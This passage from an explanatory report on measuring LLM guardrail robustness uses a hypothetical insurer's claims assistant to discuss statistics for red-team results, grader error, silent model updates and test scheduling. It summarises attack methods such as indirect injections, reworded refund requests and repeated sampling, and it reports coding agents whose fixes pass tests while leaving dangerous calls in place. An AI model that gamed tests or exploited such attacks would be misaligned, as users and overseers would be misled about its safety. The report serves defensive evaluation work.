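- Use automation to cover more ground and to estimate how often a failure occurs.
- Keep people for specialist subjects, cultural context and answers that could hurt someone in distress.

The team also concluded that securing AI systems is never finished, and recommended repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive.

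Later work mostly supports these lessons but complicates the division of labour. The competition supports keeping people involved, and results from He and colleagues show that an automated attacker can cover less ground than its success count suggests. But automated systems can now discover new attacks too. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes one that found 44 distinct indirect injections against web applications, including previously unknown kinds, three of which crossed from one application to another.

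### Automation around the clock, or a person with an idea?

Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI models, argues for constant automated testing on the grounds that most organisations either skip adversarial testing or make occasional manual efforts that can't keep up. In its product, a single request to the server starts a full test run built on garak. Fox also argues that few companies can pay experts to attack every application again after each change to a prompt or model.

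This is a good argument for automating tests that have to run often, but a weaker one for relying on automation alone. Red Hat gives no figures on what constant runs find that occasional ones miss. If an automated attacker keeps repeating one technique, running it overnight will only produce more examples of that technique. Longer runs also won't help if the grader reads only the agent's replies, because, as the Cloud Security Alliance warns, the real risk often lies in the gap between what an agent says and what it can do.

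Each method is best at a different job. The insurer should use a fixed set to notice changes and to compare two settings under identical attacks. An automated attacker is better for finding out how far a persistent attacker can get, and for trying a known weakness in many wordings and languages. People should choose the goals, look for new routes of attack through the business, and read the results that make no sense.

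The methods also build on each other's results. A claims adjuster who knows that repair shops send credit notes might wonder whether the assistant would accept one as proof that a customer is owed money. A tester tries this by hand, and it works. The automated attacker then writes 200 variations in Dutch, Polish and English, and perhaps 60 succeed. The team sorts the successful ones by technique and adds a few of each kind to the fixed test set.

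If money is short, the insurer should begin with a small fixed test set and two days of that adjuster's time. An adaptive attacker is a poor first purchase while the refund tool pays without checking the records, because the attacker would spend its budget finding new ways to ask for the same refund.

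## How much does a set of test results prove?

Suppose the insurer runs a fixed set of 300 attacks against the claims assistant and none gets an improper refund. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If each attack had a 0.5% chance of working, all 300 would still fail 22% of the time.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits a clean run reasonably well, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

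(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean attempts, it gives an upper limit of 1% with 95% confidence. That means a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time if the true rate were 1% or more. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

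The last column of the table shows what an attacker could achieve with 50 tries if the true rate were at the limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 98% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The rule also applies to false positives, so a classifier that flagged none of 110 harmless tool results could still have a false-positive rate of 2.7%. If one of n attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

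Clean runs are much stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far 520 clean attempts should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. The odds move towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur concludes that test sets of ordinary size are adequate for frequent failures but hopeless for very rare ones, so enlarging them is the wrong response to a rare catastrophe. For a less serious failure, such as an improper refund of 200 euros, a few hundred attempts are a sensible start.

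### What persistence does to a small rate

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in 50 tries, and Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that it is 98% in 392 tries.

They also show how much repetition can achieve without any clever attack. They sent 160 plainly worded requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one try each, though its grader and settings differed. Many of the requests were fairly harmless, so the 83% is better evidence of the effect of repetition than of how dangerous the model is.

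The formula has to be applied carefully when attacks differ in strength. Suppose a team tries each of 100 attacks 50 times. If each attack works 1% of the time, about 39 will work at least once. If one attack always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but more tries won't turn up a second attack that works. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied a model's randomness. Over most settings, the average success rate for a single try stayed near 20%, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

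The insurer can tell the two cases apart by repeating some attacks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores after a few tries per prompt could have quite different failure rates after many. Repetition doesn't help against a fixed control such as the payment check.

### Attempts that resemble each other

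If one fake message from the claims department fails, 49 rewordings of it will probably fail too. A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts a set of such near-copies is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the others, and 1 if a whole group always succeeds or fails together. For 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, m is 50, and a ρ of 0.5 gives:

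1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39

The upper limit after a clean run rises accordingly:

| ρ | 1,000 prompts are worth | Upper limit if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

These limits are rough. Kaur warns against treating the effective number as a real sample size and recommends a model that gives each group its own success rate, such as the beta-binomial. Under that model, a ρ of 0.5 gives a limit of 3.3%, less than half the figure in the table but eleven times the 0.3% for independent attempts. The team can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every result is the same, so it has to use earlier runs in which some attacks worked.

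Rewordings are still worth including. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested several models on each harmful request in five forms with the same meaning. On average, one form exposed 53% of the failures that all five exposed together, and three forms exposed 85%. A team that can run 300 attempts would therefore learn more from 100 attacks in three wordings each than from six attacks in 50 wordings each.

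The team also has to decide whether to count each prompt or each answer as one attempt. Kaur's example is the published report on Anthropic's model Claude 2, which gave harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had failed. Readers can estimate from this that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts would get a harmful answer. They can't estimate the share of answers that are harmful, which matters because users receive individual answers.

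With an adaptive attacker, each campaign counts as one attempt, because each message depends on the reply to the previous one. A tester who sends 100 messages while working towards one refund has made one attempt. If 20 separate campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is 13.9% per campaign.

### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far assume that each result is recorded correctly, as the payment ledger does for refunds. For other harms, such as a reply that reveals too much about a claim, teams often ask a language model to grade the results. The model marks some successful attacks as failed and some failed attacks as successful. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it grades correctly, and its specificity is the same share for failed attacks.

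Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It catches 32 of the 40 successes, but it also marks 48 of the 960 failures as successes. The report shows 80 successes, or 8%, which is twice the true rate. To work backwards from the report:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true rate = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%

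Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as graders and adds a confidence interval. The team needs the interval because it has to estimate the grader's two rates from results that people have also labelled. If the insurer checks the grader on 100 failed attacks and 50 successful ones, the interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 9%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, since nearly all the attacks failed and even a small error rate among them produces many false successes.

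When few attacks succeed, it often takes less work for people to read every result the grader marked as a success. In the example, they would read 80 results and find the 32 real successes. They could then read a random sample of the other 920 to check whether the grader misses many successes.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic scores could overstate the number of confirmed bypasses in tests of financial-services guardrails. The researchers selected 274 supposed successes whose written explanations suggested that the attack had missed its goal. One author reviewed them and overturned them all. Because these cases were chosen for being suspicious, the result does not give the grader's overall error rate.

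A crude grader can more than double the measured success rate of an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated harmful requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

Graders can also miss nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate ignored these notes and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The correction formula doesn't work for a gate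 like this, because a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100% give zero divided by zero.

Adding graders helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as two independent judges. The paper used general language tests rather than attacks, but the insurer should spend its next hour on human labels before it pays for a third grading model.

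### Failures that pass the tests

A grader can apply its criteria perfectly and still miss a failure that the criteria don't cover. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such silent failures in AI agents that repair insecure code. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced valid output.

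The researchers first checked whether the code ran and passed the available functional tests. They then examined the passing code with a security scanner and a score for how exploitable it looked. These two checks flagged 252 cases. One researcher reviewed them by hand and confirmed 170 as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had partly fixed the problem. A second researcher recoded 35 cases, and the two agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

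In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 its protection was too weak. One agent had to repair code that passed outside input to the operating system as a command. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they contained only harmless input.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of the valid runs, but this is not an estimate of how often agents fail silently, because the researchers chose tasks after the first 50 to fill gaps in their list of failure types. The agents also used one older model, and the scanner and score will have missed some weaknesses. The study does show that code can pass its functional tests and still contain a serious vulnerability, since the researchers rated 22 of the 170 cases as critical.

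Public records of silent failures have a different bias, because they omit failures that nobody discovered. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that no measurement in use at the time showed a problem.

The insurer can check for this problem with a positive control, which Kaur calls for: running the same attacks on a system known to be vulnerable. On the test copy, the team could switch off the payment check and both filters and run the 300 attacks again. If the log still shows no improper refunds, either the attacks are too weak or the log isn't recording the refunds, and the clean result on the protected assistant is little evidence that its guardrails work.

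A failed attack is evidence that a system is safe only if the attack fails more often against safe systems than unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 9. If the campaign succeeds 85% of the time even against the safe system, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

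### Comparing two scheduled runs

A team that tests on a schedule has to decide whether a change in the results is real. Suppose 6 of the 300 attacks succeeded in January and 15 in February, a rise from 2% to 5%. How strongly this suggests a real change depends on which attacks had different results in the two months. The table shows two ways to reach the same totals.

| Succeeded in both runs | Only in January | Only in February | Chance of so uneven a split if nothing had changed |
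|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 6 | 15 | 7.8% |

The last column comes from an exact McNemar test, which uses only the attacks whose results changed between the two runs. If the assistant hasn't changed, a flip is equally likely in either direction. In the first row, 10 of 11 flips went in the attackers' favour, which is hard to explain by chance. In the second row, most of the results are probably noise.

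Some noise in test results is normal. For the model in *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer differed from the majority verdict on 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. With three answers per prompt, the disagreement fell to 5%.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) uses paired tests to compare defences for an agent that manages computer networks. A fixed policy check allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, while an instruction telling the model to be careful failed in 61 of the same scenarios. The published upper limit on the policy check's failure rate is 1.58%, slightly above the 1.25% from the rule of three, because it comes from a two-sided interval.

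A team should work out the size of its runs before the first one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%, using the usual 5% significance level and separate samples of attacks, each run needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 585

A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so 590 attempts per run is a reasonable target. With 300, the team would miss the rise about half the time. Reusing the same attacks can reduce the number needed. If 3.5% of them start to work and 0.5% stop working, roughly 350 are enough. Smaller changes at lower rates require far more attempts. Kaur puts the figure at 4,670 per run for a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

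These figures again assume that the attacks are independent. If all ten new successes in February came from one template, the team has found one new weakness, and the 1.2% in the table is too small. *PACE* (2026), a study of controls for agents that use tools, accounts for such dependence by treating all the attacks on one task as a group. It also requires paired runs to use identical cases, versions and settings. When a team wants to measure the effect of a new version, only the version should differ.

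The grader has to stay the same too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that one model's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on how the grader's instructions were worded. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same criteria and graders for any comparison and checking automatic scores against human judgement. It was written for tests of what models can do, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. If the insurer has to replace its grader, it should regrade the old run's saved results with the new one.

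Even an unchanged grader can give misleading results when the model behind the assistant changes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's results correctly. It reports attack success rates of 60% for one system and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The insurer therefore needs new human labels after changing the model.

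A team that looks at many results will also see some false alarms. If it tests 20 types of attack separately each month at the 5% level, it can expect up to one false alarm a month. *PACE* specifies Holm's correction for groups of tests like this. The correction compares the smallest of the 20 probabilities with 5% ÷ 20, the next smallest with 5% ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first probability that exceeds its threshold. The insurer needs no statistical test if a single refund gets past the payment check, because that check should never let one through.

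### An attacker doesn't sample at random

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average success rate of attacks like those in the test. Attackers can choose attacks that work better than average, so their success rate may be higher than that bound.

Suppose there are a million ways to phrase a request for an undeserved refund, and 100 of them work. A random sample of 300 would miss all 100 about 97% of the time, and the team could then correctly report an upper limit of 1% on the average success rate, which is actually 0.01%. But an attacker who finds one of the 100 phrasings, or buys it from someone else, can succeed every time.

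Even for ordinary traffic, the limit holds only under a further assumption. Kaur points out that a failure could be confined to inputs that are rare in the test but common in use, in which case a clean test would set no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two public attack collections with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found measurable differences. That comparison doesn't show how much the collections differ from real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

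NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, makes a related distinction between a score on the questions in a test and a score on the wider population of similar questions. The score on the wider population has a larger margin of error, and two models can differ clearly on the test questions but not on the wider population. For the insurer, the wider population might be everything its testers could have written with the same instructions, but that still wouldn't include what a criminal with a different idea would write.

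Adaptive campaigns get closer to what the insurer wants to know because the tester, like a real attacker, searches for what works. If all twenty campaigns fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 13.9% for an attacker with the same tools, knowledge and number of tries, but a more capable attacker may succeed more often.

### Wording a claim that the results support

Given these limits, test results support only conclusions about named attacks against a named configuration on a stated date. The table uses invented results for the claims assistant.

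| Too broad | Supported by the results |
|---|---|
| "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" | "On 12 January 2027, none of 300 separately written injection attempts in the website chat led to an improper refund in the payment ledger. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of this kind was below 1%, with 95% confidence" |
| "Attackers can't get a refund through an invoice" | "On 14 January, an automated attacker with 50 tries per campaign failed in 20 out of 20 campaigns using invoices. This puts its success rate per campaign below 14%, with 95% confidence" |
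| "The new filter cut attacks by half" | "With the new filter, 9 of the same 300 attacks succeeded instead of 18. Ten stopped working and one started to work" |

Each supported claim should link to the exact configuration (model version, system prompt, filter settings and connected tools) and the list of attacks, and should include who or what graded the results. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the safety of leading models and found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and attempts. The insurer has both numbers in its log and can publish them at no extra cost.

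A claim about a successful attack needs neither a sample size nor a confidence level, provided the team can repeat the attack.

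## How long does a passed test stay valid?

The finding that none of 300 injection attempts led to an improper refund on 12 January 2027 will still be true in June, but by then the insurer will need to know whether the same attempts would still fail. A result becomes outdated when the claims assistant or the attackers' methods change.

Only a change to the system can invalidate the result of a known-positive check or a test of the payment check. The result of an adaptive campaign can go out of date even if the assistant hasn't changed, because an attacker may think of a new attack.

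### When the system changes

| Part of the claims assistant | Who changes it | How the insurer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its own developers | Version history |
| Knowledge base | Repair shops, customers, staff | Import logs |
| Tools | Its own developers | Version history |
| Guardrail settings | Its own administrators | A configuration scanner |
| Guardrail code and classifiers | The vendor | Release notes, if the vendor mentions the change |
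| Model | The provider | Release notes, if the provider mentions the change |

The last two rows are the awkward ones, because nobody at the insurer has to do anything for them to change.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a short, fixed prompt to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each endpoint gave for the first token of its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that someone has changed the model, or the software or hardware that runs it. At six providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years, a little over one per endpoint per year. Many of these changes may have made no practical difference, because the method can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

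Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but most endpoints don't return the probabilities they rely on. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that uses only the output. Its prompts have two next tokens that are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model alters how often each appears. An alarm from either method is a good reason to rerun the tests, though it can't show whether the guardrails still work.

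A model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine providers they examined also offer dated or versioned names, but only two explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety report. The study relies on public documents, so it doesn't show how often providers make unannounced changes.

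Pinning a dated model version helps, but the provider can still change the filters around it and will eventually retire it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until September.

### Whether a new version is safer

Upgrading a model can make its answers more harmful or less harmful. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 attack prompts to two generations of models from four developers and had people rate the answers for harm. Half of the prompts included an image.

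| Older and newer model | Attack success rate, all prompts | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 30% to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 12% to 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 63% to 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 31% to 33% |

The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, which may explain part of the rise. The size of the changes is uncertain because 17 people rated the older models' answers and 12 rated the newer ones'. The figures above come from the paper's table, but its text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. If the text is right, the success rate for text-only prompts on GPT rose instead of falling.

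Coding agents have become harder to attack in at least one respect. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025), the most effective attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts on most of the older agent-model combinations. It never worked on the newer version of Claude Code, and worked at most 30% of the time on the newer Cursor. Both newer versions had stopped putting full tool descriptions into the model's input. An old test result can therefore overstate the risk, and the insurer may be keeping a restriction it no longer needs.

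Ordinary refusals may carry over between versions better than resistance to attack does. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour was more stable within a model family than across families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the rate of harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, and needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. Those figures come from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, rather than from prompts written to attack the model.

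A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for one group of pages about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, without an announcement from OpenAI. A week later, GPT-4.1 also began refusing more pages about abortion. To check whether this was chance, the researchers sent one of the newly refused pages another 100 times, and the model explicitly refused 88 times.

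A single repeat is much weaker evidence. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report a small manual trial in which a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain the different results.

There is less evidence on guardrails themselves. Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's separate moderation filter stayed constant between public updates, so a vendor can keep a filter stable. By contrast, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Pozzobon in which scores from Perspective API, a service that rates text for toxicity, shifted enough over time to change the ranking of the models it scored.

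The insurer can measure change in its own assistant with a statistic from *RADE* (2026), a framework for running LLM systems safely:

drift = requests whose outcome differs between two versions ÷ requests in the fixed test set

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, refusing, passing the customer to a person or calling a tool. If 18 of 600 requests get a different outcome after an update, the drift is 3%, and someone should read those 18. Some of the changes may be improvements. Drift doesn't count changes within a type, so an assistant that still answers but now gives the wrong bank account number shows no drift.

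### The Copilot alert, CW1226324

Microsoft 365 lets companies label emails as confidential and set a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from processing them. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Other folders seem to have been unaffected, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). This timeline combines that account with The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*.

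| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues alert CW1226324, identifies a "code issue" and begins deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem |
| 10 February | Microsoft says that the problem dates from 21 January and that the fix is still rolling out |
| About 17 February | BleepingComputer, a security news site, reports the alert |
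| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Microsoft says some users have confirmed that the fix works, and expects to finish by its next update, due on 24 February |

It isn't clear when the fault began. The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of a faulty update or only of the first complaints, and Office365ITPros wondered whether the fault had always been there.

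Customers found the problem by using the product. Few other people noticed the alert for two weeks, perhaps because it described the fault only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", without mentioning that a security rule had failed. The writer at Office365ITPros, whose own organisation was on the affected list, learned of it from a reader's comment. The notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England. Ada Derana reported that the NHS told the BBC the fault had not exposed patient information.

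Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that the user had written, stored in their own Drafts and Sent Items. It said that this gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". It conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content, and said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that Copilot presumably read whole threads, including other people's messages. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left the affected organisations.

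The statement describes a limited leak, since users could already open their own sent mail. But the companies had set a rule to keep that text away from Copilot, and the rule didn't work for these two folders, even though a configuration scanner would have found it switched on the whole time.

A known-positive check would have caught the fault. The writer at Office365ITPros ran one after the fix, sending a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. A company could schedule the same test, using a labelled email with a different marker in each folder.

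If the fault began on 21 January, a daily test would have found it within a day, and a weekly test by 28 January, six days before the alert. A quarterly test would probably have missed it, because the fault lasted about 29 days and a test on a random day in a 91-day quarter had roughly a one-in-three chance of catching it. But even a daily test would have passed every time if it used only the inbox. If the fault had always been there, one test of every folder on the day the company set up the rule would have found it.

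### When the attackers change

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on attacks by autonomous hacking tools. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had shut down services or breached systems.

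The tools, such as ARTEX and Cairn, began as legitimate software for penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers often combine them with open models or illegally resold model access, and that the security firm Infrawatch has tracked them on 8,105 machines. The tools look for old, simple faults, such as default passwords and misconfigured servers. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the NCSC warned that attackers can now find weaknesses in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

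The report covers break-ins to networks and servers, not prompt injection, so it applies most directly to the insurer's databases and programming interfaces. But a prompt-injection test result would also go out of date if repeated attempts became easier. If each try against the assistant succeeds 0.1% of the time and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 5% in 50 tries to 99% in 5,000, with no change in the assistant or the quality of the attacks. If the insurer tested with 50 tries per campaign because attackers wouldn't bother with more, its result is out of date once they can easily make 5,000. The NCSC recommends limiting the number of requests per account and session, which would also limit tries against the assistant.

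Attackers can also change their attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, the agent running GPT-5.5 resisted recorded attacks best, but adaptive attackers succeeded on 65% of its tasks. Adaptive attackers succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, so switching among their models would not have protected those tasks.

### How often to test for silent breakages

Industrial safety equipment can fail without anyone noticing. An emergency valve may get stuck open, for example, and nobody will know until someone tries to close it. Engineers who follow IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, schedule proof tests to find such hidden faults and calculate how much of the time the equipment is likely to be broken between tests.

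The same calculation works for a guardrail that can stop inspecting without raising an alarm. Let λ be the number of silent breakages a year and T the test interval in years. If the guardrail works just after a test, the chance that it has broken by time t is:

1 − e^(−λt)

The average of this chance over the whole interval is the share of time the guardrail is broken and nobody knows:

share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT) ≈ λT ÷ 2 when λT is small

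The approximation holds because a breakage occurs, on average, halfway between two tests, so it lasts about half an interval before the next test detects it.

| Test interval | λ = 0.5 a year | λ = 2 a year | λ = 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 6% | 21% | 48% |
| Monthly | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| Weekly | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| Daily | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

At two breakages a year, quarterly testing leaves the guardrail broken and unnoticed for about 78 days a year. Weekly testing reduces that to 7 days, and daily testing to one.

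### Breakages the test can't see

These figures assume that the test detects every breakage. Suppose instead that a daily known-positive check detects 80% of them, and that only a thorough yearly test finds the rest. With λ = 2, the visible breakages occur 1.6 times a year and the hidden ones 0.4 times:

- Visible breakages, tested daily: about 0.2% of the time
- Hidden breakages, tested yearly: about 17.6% of the time

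The guardrail is then broken and unnoticed nearly 18% of the time, despite the daily check. Running that check every hour would barely help, because it would still miss the same breakages. Running the thorough test every quarter would cut that to about 5%. The inbox-only test of Copilot is an extreme case, because it would not have detected the fault at all, however often it ran.

### What the model assumes

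In the model, breakages occur at a constant rate. This is nearly true of valves, but software usually breaks when somebody changes it, so its breakages cluster around releases. Testing after every known change would catch many of them immediately, and scheduled tests would then be needed to find those that follow unannounced changes.

It also assumes that repairs are instant. Microsoft was still rolling out its fix 16 days after the alert. If each repair took 16 days and λ were 2, the guardrail would not work for about another 9% of the year, though the team would know about this downtime. The insurer can switch off the refund and email tools until the repair is done, as it can during an outage.

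A guardrail that is broken 2% of the time may miss far more than 2% of attacks, because attackers don't always strike at random times. An attacker can easily use automated tools to probe the assistant every hour and attack when the guardrail fails.

### Estimating the breakage rate

Nobody seems to have published a value of λ for LLM guardrails. The nearest outside figure is from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, who found about one change per endpoint per year, but they counted changes to models. Most of those changes may leave the guardrails working, and guardrails also break for reasons unrelated to the model.

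The insurer can estimate λ from its own test records. If f is the share of tests that find a new breakage:

λ = −ln(1 − f) ÷ T

Suppose the insurer tests nine routes every quarter for a year and repairs each fault it finds. If 6 of the 36 tests find a new breakage, f is one sixth and λ is about 0.7 a year for each route. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.6. If no test finds a breakage over these nine route-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit for λ of 3 ÷ 9, or about 0.33 a year.

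The estimate leaves out breakages that the tests can't detect and faults that appear and disappear between two tests. The team should therefore also count faults that customers or staff report, and use change logs to work out when each one began. If one release breaks three routes, that counts as one event, so the confidence interval should be wider than it would be for three separate breakages.

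Turning the approximation around gives the interval needed to keep the broken share below a target:

T ≈ 2 × target share ÷ λ

For a target of 2%, the insurer would have to test about every 49 days if λ is 0.3, but every 9 days if λ is 1.6. The shorter interval is safer until the insurer's records narrow the range of λ.

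## What should the schedule contain, and what happens after a failure?

An insurer with a new assistant has no records to calculate a test interval from, so it will probably start with one that somebody else has set. Several organisations publish advice on how often to red-team an LLM application, and some regulators have rules that cover it.

### What the guidance recommends

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests quarterly tests for high-risk agents and half-yearly tests for the rest, with extra tests after a significant change such as a model upgrade or a new tool. Microsoft calls these intervals a reasonable start. It explains why the interval should depend on risk and rate of change, but not why it chose three and six months.

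Microsoft's security benchmark, *MCSB v2 artificial intelligence security*, instead recommends monthly or quarterly exercises, and in its worked example a shop's chatbot gets them monthly. A company that followed both pages could end up testing a product-recommendation chatbot more often than an assistant that pays refunds.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends automated scans on every deployment and on a schedule, plus human-led exercises at intervals that match each agent's risk, but it doesn't specify how long those intervals should be. It also recommends that these tests cover detection rules and response procedures as well as guardrails. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends testing regularly, and at least before deployment. NHI Management Group's *Why do one-time LLM red team reports lose value so quickly?* states that no universal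 standard exists for how often to retest.

The advice is more consistent about what to test. Microsoft recommends that each run combine the original attacks with new ones, so the team doesn't keep repeating the same set. OWASP AI Exchange says a report should list what the team did not test, because "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety".

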